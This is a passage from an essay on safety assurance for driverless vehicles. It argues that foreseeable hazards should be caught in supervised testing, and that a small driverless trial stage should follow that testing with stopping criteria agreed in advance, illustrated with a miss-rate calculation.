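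The usual reply, that nobody can find every dangerous condition in advance, is surely true. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, says in *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems* that autonomous systems will meet unanticipated situations in use and may therefore need continuing assurance. But the reply doesn't cover conditions that developers could have foreseen. Traffic law already required Waymo's vehicles to stop for school buses, and floods are a familiar hazard for drivers in Texas. A supervised winter trial would probably have revealed the danger of low sun too.

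The reply is stronger for problems that depend on scale, such as the queue of requests for help in San Francisco, though a simulation might have revealed that problem. It is strongest for changes in people's behaviour. Pedestrians may step out more boldly once they learn that the shuttle always stops, and a test with a driver on board may not show this. Supervised tests also put the public at risk, as the crash in Tempe showed, because people are bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene.

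There is therefore a good case for running a small driverless stage after supervised testing, but a poor one for replacing that testing with it. The stage should meet the acceptance criterion on the best evidence available, since otherwise people on the first streets would face extra danger for the benefit of people on later ones. The town should agree in advance on what would end the stage. If the detector is as good as the developer predicts, it has about a 1% chance of missing 20 or more people in the four weeks. If the rule is to stop at 20 misses, the low-sun problem would end the stage after about two weeks, provided that someone reviews the recordings every day.
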